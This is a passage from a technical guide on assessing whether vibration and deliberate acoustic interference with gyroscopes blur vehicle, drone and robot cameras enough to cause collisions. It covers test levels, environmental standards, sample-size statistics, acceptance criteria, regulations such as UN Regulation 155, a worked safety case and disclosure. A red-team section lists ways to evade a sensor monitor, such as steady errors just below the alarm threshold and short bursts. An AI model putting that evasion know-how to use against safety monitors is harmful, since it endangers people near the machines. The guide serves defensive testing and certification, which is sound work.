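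When testing the complete camera, the assessor should place the test chart as far away as the room allows, because sideways shaking looks much worse at close range. The assessor should record video at the longest exposure the camera uses.

In their drone study, Li and colleagues carried results from one level of testing to the next by putting the gimbal's measured response to sound into a flight simulator. They modelled the gimbal's movement as proportional to the strength of the sound. An assessor can check this by measuring at several sound levels. The rule may not hold above the loudest level tested, because an amplifier can overload or a lens can reach its stop.

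The simulator should also be checked against the real camera. If the detector misses a dummy in 30% of the real camera's frames but in only 10% of frames with simulated blur, the simulated collision count is probably too low. The assessor should also carry a few randomly chosen sounds up to each level along with the worst ones, because the sound that causes the longest smear may not cause the most detection errors.

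### What existing environmental tests cover

Suppliers often answer questions about vibration with a certificate. The usual reference for road vehicles is ISO 16750-3, *Mechanical loads*, which ISO last revised in 2023. A laboratory fixes the part to a vibration table and shakes it while the temperature cycles between hot and cold extremes. The aim is to avoid malfunctions and breakage, mainly from fatigue. ISO warns against assuming that a part that passes in the laboratory would also pass in the field.

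The part does have to work during some of the shaking. The previous edition (ISO, 2012) required it to operate at functional status A, the strictest of five classes, for 200 minutes of each 480-minute temperature cycle. In the cold phase, the check lasted only long enough to confirm that the part worked. *General*, the first part of the series (ISO, 2023), lets the customer and the supplier choose which functions the part must perform. If they require only uninterrupted video, a camera can pass while every frame is blurred.

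The test frequencies are also far below those at which many gyroscopes resonate. The 2012 edition shook parts on the car's body at 10 to 1,000 Hz and parts on the engine at up to 2,000 Hz, whereas ultrasound begins at about 20,000 Hz. The current edition revised some vibration profiles, but it still covers loads outside the test range only if the customer and supplier agree to add them. ISO also advises against applying the series directly to integrated circuits, such as gyroscope chips.

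In the 2012 edition, ISO required the laboratory to include the bracket if the vehicle used one. In the current edition, ISO prefers tests without it, because a bracket on a vibration table can make the loads much higher or lower than in the vehicle. A recent certificate may therefore contain no evidence about whether the bracket resonates.

IEC 60068-2-65, published by the international body for electrical standards (IEC, 2013), covers testing for vibration caused by sound. The laboratory fills a chamber with noise or sends it along a tube past the part, then checks for mechanical weakness or degraded performance. Image quality could count as performance if the camera's specification includes it. IEC says these tests are normally unnecessary below 120 decibels, but researchers have disturbed motion sensors at about 110 decibels.

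Broadband noise is also a weak test of a narrow resonance. If a laboratory spreads 120 decibels evenly from 10 to 10,000 Hz, a band 50 Hz wide receives only 1/200 of the power, or about 97 decibels. For a sensor that responds only within that band, a 110-decibel tone there would deliver 20 times as much power. IEC's scope sets no upper frequency, but its example spectra come from aircraft, fans and noisy machinery, whose noise is mostly audible.

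Military noise tests are much louder. CP North America's *MIL-STD-810G*, a computer supplier's summary of an older edition of the US military standard, gives a range of 10 to 10,000 Hz and pressures equivalent to roughly 168 to 193 decibels. The test checks functional performance, structural integrity or both, and the listed effects of the noise include optical misalignment. The test could strongly disturb an accelerometer that resonates at an audible frequency, but it doesn't cover ultrasound, which begins at twice the test's highest frequency. The later edition, the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-810H*, sets no test specifications and describes how to tailor tests to the equipment's use, so the phrase "tested to MIL-STD-810" means little without the test plan.

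According to *RTCA/DO-160 Section 8 Standard Overview* by ATEC, a supplier of test equipment, the aviation vibration test verifies that equipment can operate "or will not be damaged". A buyer should ask which of the two the equipment's supplier showed. NASA uses its acoustic noise requirement to make sure spacecraft survive launch, and the main concern is structural fatigue.

Judging by their published scopes, none of these standards requires a laboratory to measure false motion or blur, and none clearly covers ultrasound. A supplier who has already booked a vibration table can fill part of this gap cheaply by logging the gyroscope and filming a test chart throughout the test, but ultrasound needs a separate test.

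### The sample-size calculation

Suppose a machine fails in a share p of runs. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a series of n tests produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is close to 3 / n when n is large. At any failure rate above the limit, a series without failures would occur less than one time in twenty.

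| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |

A good machine can still fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 0.1%, it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 runs. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 runs to support the same claim of a failure rate under 1%, but this machine would pass it 92% of the time.

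The assessor has to choose the plan in advance. Extending the series to 473 runs after seeing one failure in 299 gives a machine with a 1% failure rate a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

### Why 1,800 frames can count as 12 runs

The formula requires independent runs, and neighbouring video frames are not independent. The 2021 road test recorded 1,800 frames in 12 videos. If an owner recorded the same amount without a single error, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.17% if each frame counted as a run, but 22% if each video did.

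A standard formula for grouped data gives values between these extremes:

effective number of runs = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the total number of frames, m is the number in each video, and ρ is the correlation between errors in frames of the same video, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The 1,800 frames give as much information as about 13 independent runs if ρ is 0.9, and about 24 if it is 0.5. The correlation is likely to be high in a five-second video, so an assessor who hasn't measured it should count videos instead of frames.

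Repeated videos can be dependent too. Fifty approaches to one dummy in one car park mostly repeat a single test. A new run should change the place, the light, and the dummy's clothing and position. It should also restart the sound, because the direction of the false motion depends on when the vibration occurs relative to the sensor's readings.

### How low the failure rate must be

For natural vibration, the number of tests needed depends on how often the machine encounters it. Suppose each vehicle in a fleet of 10,000 encounters harmful vibration 100 times a year, a person is in the path in one case out of 50, and every failure leads to a collision. A failure rate of 1% would then cause 200 collisions a year. Reducing that to one collision in ten years would require a failure rate of 0.0005%, and demonstrating that rate directly would take about 600,000 runs without a failure.

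No owner can do that many runs on a track. Simulation can, but more runs don't correct an error in the simulator. The assessor can also split the claim. If only one vibration event in 1,000 is severe enough to cause failures, the allowed failure rate within those events is 0.5%, and 598 runs under severe vibration without a failure would be enough. The assessor then needs road recordings to show how rare severe events are, and separate tests to show that milder ones are harmless. Ten vehicles used in the same way would cause 0.2 collisions a year at a 1% failure rate, so even a small fleet may need more than 299 runs.

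For deliberate interference, the assessor instead searches for the worst sound the attacker could produce and does all the runs with that sound.

### Acceptance criteria

The assessor needs to write a pass or fail rule for each run before testing, based on lost time or distance rather than detection rate. The limits below use about two-thirds of the tolerable loss, a share chosen by judgement, and leave the rest as a margin for worn brakes, wet roads and measurement error.

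| Case | Available | A run fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Car at 50 km/h, person detectable at 50 m, gentle braking | 1.1 s | The tracker lists the person more than 0.7 s late, or drops them afterwards |
| Car at 100 km/h, empty lane, driver one second behind | 28 m gap | The car loses more than 15 km/h for no reason |
| Drone at 10 m/s, tree detectable at 20 m | 0.25 s | The drone starts to brake more than 0.15 s late |
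| Warehouse robot at 1.5 m/s, person detectable at 5 m | 2.1 s | The robot starts to brake more than 1.4 s late |
| The same robot in an aisle with 0.5 m to spare | 0.5 m | Its position is wrong by more than 0.3 m, during the sound or on the trip afterwards |

A detection is late if it comes later than the distance in the table allows. Judging lateness against a silent run would let a detector that is always slow pass. The assessor should still repeat the runs in silence, because a machine that fails equally often without sound needs a better detector rather than better vibration protection.

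The criteria should also cover the monitor. It has to stay below an agreed number of false alarms per hour under ordinary vibration, and raise the alarm under harmful sound early enough for the fallback to work within the same time limit.

### Testers who know the protections

A test with one fixed sound mainly shows that the protection works against that sound. The owner should therefore give a separate team the design documents, including the monitor's thresholds, the filter settings and the fallback rules, and ask them to make the machine fail.

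The team can do much of this work without a loudspeaker by adding false readings to recorded sensor data and replaying them through the monitor. They should try the evasions described earlier, such as steady errors just below the alarm threshold, short bursts, and errors that also affect the reference sensor. They should also check whether repeated alarms can keep the machine in its fallback. Any false motion that works in replay then needs a test with real sound, because the physical sensor may be unable to produce it.

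If the team tries 40 variations and one works, this counts as a successful attack, not a 2.5% failure rate. The assessor repeats that variation to find out how reliably it works. The time the team needed is also evidence for the elapsed-time grade in the attack feasibility rating.

After the developers fix the problems the team finds, the final test should include sounds and scenes that nobody used during the repair. Otherwise, it will mostly show that the developers fixed the known cases.

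### Retest after changes

A change doesn't always require repeating the whole test sequence. The assessor can start at the lowest level that the change affects, repeat the levels above it, and finish with a few runs of the whole machine.

| Change | Start again at |
|---|---|
| Gyroscope model, chip supplier or sampling rate | Sensor alone |
| Lens, bracket, housing, exposure settings or stabiliser software | Complete camera |
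| Detector, confidence threshold or tracker settings | Camera with perception software |
| Planner, braking limits or fallback rules | Simulation |

Testers can easily overlook the sampling rate, which a software update can change. After such a change, a previously harmless tone may alias to a slow false rotation.

The assessor can replay stored video to test changes that affect only the detector, which makes hundreds of runs practical. Replay isn't enough once the machine's driving changes, because a car that brakes earlier would record different images.

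*AC 21-16G*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, has a useful rule for reusing old environmental test data. Officials may accept the data if a detailed comparison clearly shows that the design changes won't harm the equipment's resistance, so whoever wants to skip a test has to justify it. Car buyers should also check the edition named on a certificate, because ISO lets parts already in development before July 2023 follow the old requirements. ISO has listed the current edition for revision since March 2025, so the requirements may change again.

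### Common testing errors

The assessor has to test more than one camera and sweep each one separately. Trippel and colleagues' pairs of chips behaved alike, but a finished camera also has a lens, glue and screws that vary. If the second camera's resonance is 2% away from the first's, the first camera's worst tone moves the second's mass only about a quarter as far, so testing the second camera only at that tone would make it look safer than it is. Even if three cameras pass, up to 63% of the production line could still be faulty by the same formula, so the assessor also needs the supplier's data on how much the parts vary.

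A test at a single temperature can miss a weakness because materials soften or stiffen as the temperature changes. ISO vibration tests vary the temperature during shaking to bring out responses that wouldn't occur at room temperature. Heat also shifts a sensor's sampling clock, which changes the frequency of the false motion, so the worst tone may differ between a cool morning and a hot afternoon.

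An average over all pitches can hide a narrow weak band. The two weak bands in the Los Alamos webcam test covered less than a fifth of the range below 200 Hz. If the other pitches had no effect, the fall of nearly 10% in those bands would average out to less than 2% over the whole range. The first search in *Giving AI a Headache* used steps of 10 to 50 Hz, and one of the bands was only about 10 Hz wide, so the larger steps could have missed it. The researchers chose the bands for closer study by looking for visible distortion, which could miss a blur that affects the detector but not a human viewer. An assessor should report the worst band alongside the average and run the detector on the sweep itself.

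## Write the safety case against the rules and standards

Test results don't show that a machine is acceptably safe until the assessor connects them to a claim and to the applicable laws and standards. Making these connections requires care for sound and vibration, because the main engineering standards sort hazards by cause, and several causes can blur a camera image in the same way.

### One blurred image, three standards

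Carmakers use three standards for hazards of this kind. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, or hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a lens drive with a failed position sensor. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough, such as a detector that misses people in fog. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks.

Acoustic injection doesn't fit neatly into any of these standards. The gyroscope works normally again when the sound stops, so an engineer who looks for a fault finds none. The detector then fails on the blurred image much as it would in fog, but ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. That leaves ISO/SAE 21434, which defines cybersecurity as the protection of a vehicle's functions and its electrical or electronic components against threat scenarios. This definition isn't limited to networks or software, and a gyroscope is an electronic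 component, so the standard covers a deliberate acoustic attack on one.

| Cause of the blur | Standard that covers it |
|---|---|
| A failed sensor in the lens drive | ISO 26262 |
| An engine, a rough road or the vehicle's own loudspeaker shakes an intact camera | ISO 21448 |
| A person plays a tone to disturb the gyroscope | ISO/SAE 21434 |

The gap therefore lies mostly in how companies divide the work. The security team may rate the attack as very hard and accept the risk, while the safety team leaves it out because it is an attack. Nobody then runs the detector on the blurred images. ISO 26262 requires companies to keep the two disciplines in contact, but that alone doesn't make either team responsible for the test. A simple remedy is to write a single hazard entry, such as "the front camera's image is too blurred to detect a person for more than 0.7 seconds", and list all the causes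 under it. The teams can then share the detector and tracker results, which depend on the blur and not on its cause.

All three standards are voluntary, although contracts often require them. UN Regulation 155, the main cybersecurity law for vehicles, mentions them only in a footnote, as examples of what an approval authority's staff should know about risk assessment.

### What UN Regulation 155 requires for sensors

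The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is binding in the countries that apply it and covers cars, vans, trucks, buses, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the security company VicOne, the regulation applies to all new vehicles in the EU from 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain from 1 June 2026. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for up to three years, and an approval for each vehicle type.

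An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. Two entries mention sensors:

- **Entry 16.3** is "Interference with short range wireless systems or sensors". It belongs to a group about connectivity, so it may mean only wireless sensors. The matching protection, security controls on systems with remote access, would do nothing against sound.
- **Entry 32.1** includes "Manipulation of the information collected by a sensor". The example is a magnet that tampers with a sensor on the gearbox.

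The second entry fits better because sound, like the magnet, makes an intact sensor give a false reading without changing any software. A manufacturer who disputes the comparison must still assess "any other relevant risk", because UNECE requires an exhaustive risk assessment that goes beyond the list. If a listed protection is irrelevant or insufficient, the manufacturer must find another that works. The annex includes the useful protection of comparing data from different sources, as in the check of a gyroscope against visual odometry. UNECE lists it for falsified driving data, not for entry 32.1.

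The approval authority must also test a vehicle to confirm that the documented protections exist. It tests only a sample of them and focuses on the risks that the manufacturer rated as high. A roadside acoustic attack rated very low will probably never be in that sample, so the manufacturer may be the only one to test for it. The regulation does not cover natural vibration because no attacker is involved.

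### The UN and EU rules on automated driving

UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two texts with different legal force. One, UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. A country that votes for such a regulation must start its own procedure for adopting it, but the regulation binds manufacturers only through national law.

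The other text, draft UN Regulation 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the members object within six months of 30 July 2026. It is therefore still a draft at the end of 2026 and can't take effect before late January 2027.

Neither text sets a single performance figure. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the core of the global regulation as a safety case. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds virtual, track and road testing, a safety management system and monitoring after launch. UN News (2026) reports that test environments must also meet strict credibility criteria, so a manufacturer that relies on simulated blur should have the comparison with a real camera ready. According to GlobalAutoRegs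 (2026), UNECE's working party has also submitted a guidance document on safety cases and evidence for the forum's November 2026 session.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding EU rules for fully automated vehicles on set routes, in set areas and in car parks. It requires these vehicles to be free of unreasonable risk in both functional safety and "operational safety". Operational safety covers hazards that arise without a system fault, including missed or false detections and disturbances such as fog or sunlight. The list of examples is open, so a camera blurred by a rough road belongs there even though vibration isn't mentioned. The regulation also requires manufacturers to manage sensor wear over the vehicle's life, which would include a lens that slowly works loose.

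It is harder to tell which rules cover deliberate acoustic interference. The Commission requires protection from "unauthorised access" in accordance with UN Regulation 155, and a loudspeaker can disturb a sensor without any such access. However, the Commission's definition of malfunctioning behaviour includes unintended behaviour "with respect to its design intent". A gyroscope that reports rotation while stationary fits that definition, so the manufacturer can't exclude the hazard from its safety work just because no part is broken.

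The European Commission amended these rules in March 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). Manufacturers can now get approval for automated valet parking without the earlier limit on vehicle numbers, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). A car parking at 5 km/h would stay in range of a fixed sound source for about 11 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds at 50 km/h.

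A different regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), covers cars with a supervising driver and includes duties to monitor the assistance system in use. According to an EU act on EUR-Lex, it applies voluntarily in the EU to cars with such a system.

### The United States and China

US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no authority approves a design before sale. No federal standard covers car cybersecurity. In voluntary guidance from 2022, NHTSA asks manufacturers to consider sensor manipulation, such as lidar jamming and camera blinding. Manufacturers do have a binding general duty to recall vehicles with a safety defect, and NHTSA can investigate a perception problem without a specific rule, as it did in its inquiries into unexpected braking.

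New federal requirements for camera tests look unlikely in the short term. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes regulatory relief for manufacturers during the first half of 2026. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* covers a research project on how 81 existing standards apply to new vehicle designs. However, NHTSA (2026) also asked for comments on the draft global regulation, partly to inform any future U.S. action.

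China's mandatory vehicle cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Its technical requirements focus on external connections, communication, software updates and data, so a manufacturer can't use compliance as evidence that a vehicle withstands acoustic interference. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told UNECE's working party in January 2026 that a national regulation on automated driving builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions. Manufacturers who want to sell in China should check whether those provisions include sensor tests.

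### Robots and drones

Robot makers in the EU will soon have the clearest legal duty. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires control systems to withstand intended and unintended external influences, including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. This covers both floor vibration and deliberate acoustic attacks, so nobody has to decide whether sound counts as a cyberattack. The directive also requires resistance to external influences but doesn't mention malicious attempts.

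The regulation also requires an independent assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partly "self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this includes a detector that stops learning before sale. The maker of a robot that relies on a camera to stop when people are near should settle this early, because an independent assessment takes time to arrange.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, (EU) 2024/2847, covers most products with a data connection, including many robots and their separately sold components. It excludes vehicles under EU type approval and certified aircraft. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited weaknesses and severe incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. Their remaining duties, such as designing products securely and handling weaknesses, apply from 11 December 2027.

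ISO 10218:2025, the revised standard for industrial robots, now includes cybersecurity where it affects safety. It is voluntary and covers robot arms and the cells they work in. Driverless warehouse trucks fall under another voluntary standard, ISO 3691-4, so the maker of an arm on a wheeled base needs both.

In the EU, Regulations 2019/945 and 2019/947 set binding requirements for drones according to the risk of the flight. A small drone in the lowest category needs no permission for each flight. For riskier flights, the operator usually completes a standard risk assessment called SORA, which covers, among other things, whether the drone's design suits adverse environmental conditions. The operator can enter vibration test results under that item, but it isn't meant for attacks, so deliberate acoustic interference needs a separate entry. In the United States, the FAA requires the pilot of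 a small drone to check before flight that it is in a safe condition, but this check wouldn't reveal a resonance in the gimbal.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 add

Two voluntary documents help with the content of the safety case. The first, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), deals with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by insufficient outputs of an AI component, such as a missed pedestrian, or by errors in the component's development or hardware. The developer has to derive safety requirements for the component, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and keep checking the component in service. For vibration, the developer needs a written requirement, for example that the detector finds a person at 40 metres when the image is smeared by up to 5 pixels in any direction. The test data must then contain enough such images.

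UL 4600 is a US standard for evaluating autonomous products that work without human supervision. It requires a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, and an independent assessor to check it. It has long lists of topics that the developer must either address or justify leaving out, which makes hazards harder to overlook, but it sets no pass mark. It also requires indicators that show in service whether a claim still holds. A suitable indicator would be the number of times per 1,000 kilometres that the gyroscope and the camera give conflicting measurements of the car's rotation.

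| Text | Status in late 2026 | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding where countries apply it, including the EU | Deliberate sound |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Binding only through national law | Safety case for automated driving |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force | Safety case for automated driving |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Binding in the EU | Natural vibration, missed and false detections |
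| NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance | Voluntary | Sensor manipulation |
| GB 44495-2024 | Binding in China | Mainly connections, updates and data |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding from 20 January 2027 | Both causes, for robots |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting binding now, other duties from 11 December 2027 | Weaknesses in connected products |
| EU drone regulations | Binding in the EU | Environmental conditions, for riskier flights |
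| ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/SAE 21434, ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 10218, UL 4600 | Voluntary | Each its own field |

### A worked safety case for one camera

This example safety case covers the forward camera behind the windscreen in a fleet of 200 driverless taxis in one city. Each taxi has the same eight fixed-focus cameras as the car in the earlier inventory. The test results are invented, but the reasoning would be the same with real ones.

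**Claim.** On city streets at up to 50 km/h, natural vibration of the front camera causes at most one collision with a person across the fleet in ten years, and no known acoustic attack on the camera or motion sensor is rated above low for feasibility.

The first half of the claim needs enough test runs to support it. If the taxis meet vibration and people as often as the vehicles in the earlier fleet example, the fleet has 400 vibration events a year with a person in the path. If one in 100 is severe, the fleet has four severe events a year. A limit of one collision in ten years then allows a failure rate of 2.5% in those events, and 119 test runs without a failure support that rate at 95% confidence.

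The share of severe events also needs evidence. Among 2,000 recorded events, nine were severe, which gives an upper limit of about 0.8%, below the assumed 1%. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so together they support the claim at about 90% confidence. An assessor who wants 95% overall needs more of both kinds of data.

To find the sub-claims, the assessor follows each chain from the sensor to the collision. In *SoK*, the survey of vehicle attacks by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, each link in a chain has a condition under which it passes the error on. Each sub-claim states that one of these conditions can't occur. For the survey, two experts drew each chain separately and then compared their drawings. A manufacturer can do the same cheaply by asking a second engineer to draw the chain without seeing the first drawing.

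| Path | Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensor to stabiliser | No program shifts or warps the frames | Drawings; written answers from the camera supplier and the software developer; a test chart moved less than half a pixel in a sound sweep | A software update could add a stabiliser |
| Inertial sensor to gimbal | There is no gimbal | Drawings | None |
| Loose lens or autofocus part | The lens moves less than 1 micrometre, or a third of a pixel | Test chart filmed by three cameras from different batches | Three cameras can't represent a production line, so the supplier samples every batch |
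| Mount or housing | In severe vibration the bracket rocks by at most 0.1 degrees, and the tracker lists a person at most 0.7 seconds late | Bracket measurements; 119 runs with a dummy and no failure | Old brackets and replacement windscreens |
| Inertial sensor to navigation software | A false yaw rate of 0.05 radians per second moves the estimated position by less than 0.3 metres | Sound test of the chip, which gave at most this rate; replayed drives with false readings | The lidar correction may fail in a tunnel |

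The last row depends on how often the lidar corrects the position. At 50 km/h, a false yaw rate of 0.05 radians per second moves the estimated position sideways by 0.35 metres in one second. A correction has to arrive at least every 0.9 seconds to keep the error below 0.3 metres. The assessor therefore needs to find the longest gap between corrections on the taxis' actual routes, because an average would not show how long the gap is in the tunnel.

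The assessor has to rate the attacks again for the second half of the claim, because the earlier ratings were for a vehicle whose stabiliser reads a gyroscope, which this camera doesn't have. Someone could still fix a vibrating device to the windscreen frame or play sound at the motion sensor. Suppose both attacks rate as low if the taxis park in a locked depot, but the vibration attack rises to medium in an open yard. The argument then depends on the locked depot, so the operator has to treat parking there as a condition of use.

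**Conditions of use.** The taxis stay below 50 km/h and park in the locked depot. Workshops film a test chart after replacing a windscreen. Nobody mounts a loudspeaker on the windscreen frame. The camera's exposure never exceeds 30 milliseconds.

**Triggers for review.** The operator reopens the case after any of these events:

- The supplier or the software developer makes a change that calls for a retest, such as an update that adds stabilisation.
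- Somebody demonstrates an acoustic attack on a moving camera from more than 10 metres away.
- Severe vibration exceeds 1% of events, or any taxi detects a person late under vibration.
- The fleet grows. With 2,000 taxis, the same claim would allow a failure rate of only 0.25%, which takes 1,197 runs without a failure.

The case also needs to state what would prove it wrong. Its weakest point is probably the assumption that the milder 99% of vibration events are harmless, because the 119 runs don't test it. Replaying recorded mild events through the detector would be an easy way to look for counterexamples.

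### Monitoring in service

Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer must monitor vehicles continually after registration and be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs. It must report the results of this monitoring to the approval authority at least once a year and confirm that its protections still work. UNECE doesn't specify which signals to log, so the safety case has to list them.

The EU's recording rules for automated vehicles don't fill this gap. The European Commission requires a record of events such as collisions, emergency operation and system failures. If the detector finds a person two seconds late and the car still stops normally, there may be no such event to record. The clock need only be accurate to one second, about the time a car takes to pass a roadside loudspeaker at 50 km/h. An operator who wants to investigate blur should therefore also log image sharpness, the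 gyroscope's readings and how far they disagree with visual odometry, all on the same precise clock.

Comparing alarms across the fleet helps to separate causes. If one taxi raises alarms all over the city, its bracket is the first thing to check. If many taxis raise alarms at the same place, the cause is probably the road surface or a sound source there.

The operator can estimate how often false alarms would cluster in one place by chance. If each taxi drives 10 hours a day and its monitor gives one false alarm per million frames, the fleet has about 216 false alarms daily. If each alarm is equally likely to occur on any of 500 stretches of road, five or more would occur on the same stretch in a day only about once every three weeks. That is rare enough for the operator to send someone to look each time.

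In the United States, crash reports are the main source of public data. NHTSA (2026) asked to renew incident reporting for automated driving and some driver-assistance systems for three years, with streamlined requirements. These reports can show that a car hit someone, but they are unlikely to show that sound had blurred its camera's image unless the manufacturer kept the logs.

Monitoring may need to last for decades. UNECE defines the post-production period as lasting until the last vehicle of the type is off the road, and the manufacturer's security system must cover it. GlobalAutoRegs lists a request for guidance on the legal basis for such duties after production ends, so a buyer shouldn't rely on the regulation alone. The purchase contract can state how long the manufacturer will monitor the camera and supply updates.

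### Disclosure and the supplier's duties

Suppose a researcher finds that the taxis' motion sensor responds strongly to a certain tone. The manufacturer needs a published contact address and someone who can repeat the test. It also has to tell the sensor's supplier, whose other customers may have the same problem. A software update can't change a chip's resonance, but it can often limit the harm, for example by tightening the check against wheel speeds. Researchers and manufacturers usually agree on a publication date that leaves time for this.

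The eventual notice should name the affected products and the protective steps, such as parking in a locked yard, but it doesn't have to give the frequency. Publishing nothing would harm operators, who can't change how they park or inspect their vehicles if they don't know about the weakness.

A published experiment wouldn't by itself start the 24-hour deadline under the Cyber Resilience Act, because the deadline applies when a malicious actor has exploited the weakness. The manufacturer should still repeat the feasibility rating in response. Under Regulation 155, information about new attacks belongs in the yearly report, or in an earlier one if the matter is urgent.

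Suppliers of car cameras have no approval of their own under Regulation 155. As the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, only vehicle manufacturers can obtain one, and they must identify supply-chain risks and pass security requirements on to suppliers. Contracts are one way to do this. For a camera, the contract should require the supplier to:

- give the exact part numbers of the inertial sensors, and notice before any substitution
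- provide the results of sound tests on the finished camera, under confidentiality if necessary
- state the sampling rate and filter settings, and announce changes to them
- report a newly found weakness within an agreed number of days.

A supplier may object that these details are trade secrets. Regulation 155 requires the approval authority to treat such information as confidential, but the manufacturer and its suppliers must still make enough of it available for the checks.

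### Whether a specific test is needed

Some regulators and engineers would leave the rules as they are. Regulation 155 already requires a manufacturer to assess every relevant risk, test its protections and keep them effective. If regulators added a fixed acoustic test, a supplier could tune a sensor to pass at the listed frequencies and leave it weak at others, and the list would become outdated as sensors changed. Participants in a 2022 workshop on the regulation concluded that its main effect came from the risk analysis and that the threat list shouldn't become a checklist, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022). UNECE's automated driving rules follow the same approach. GlobalAutoRegs records Japan's representative saying that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

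The argument for a specific requirement is that those general duties leave gaps in practice. Authorities concentrate their tests on risks with high ratings, and the usual vibration certificates don't measure blur or cover ultrasound. Buyers have no common figure for comparing how well cameras resist vibration and ultrasound. General duties also work only if the manufacturer thinks of the hazard, which a named example makes more likely. UNECE's vehicle forum set a precedent for adding one in June 2023, when it adopted better explanations and examples of spoofing threats for the regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023).

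The disagreement depends on how many manufacturers already include acoustic injection in their risk assessments, which outsiders can't check. Approval authorities could find out, because they share each approval and its supporting documents in a common database. A new rule would add little if most assessments cover acoustic injection, but if few do, the argument that existing duties suffice would be much weaker.

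A modest change seems justified for now. UNECE could add sound to the magnet example in its threat list and define a common measurement of the longest smear, in pixels, at the camera's longest exposure over a stated range of frequencies that includes ultrasound. The manufacturer would report the figure without having to meet a limit, and the safety case would still have to show that it is low enough for the intended use. Reporting without a limit avoids most of the harm of a pass mark, although a supplier could still tune a camera to the stated range. The measurement would add little work, since a laboratory can film a test chart during a sound sweep in an afternoon. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the new automated driving rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, which leaves room for such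 an addition.
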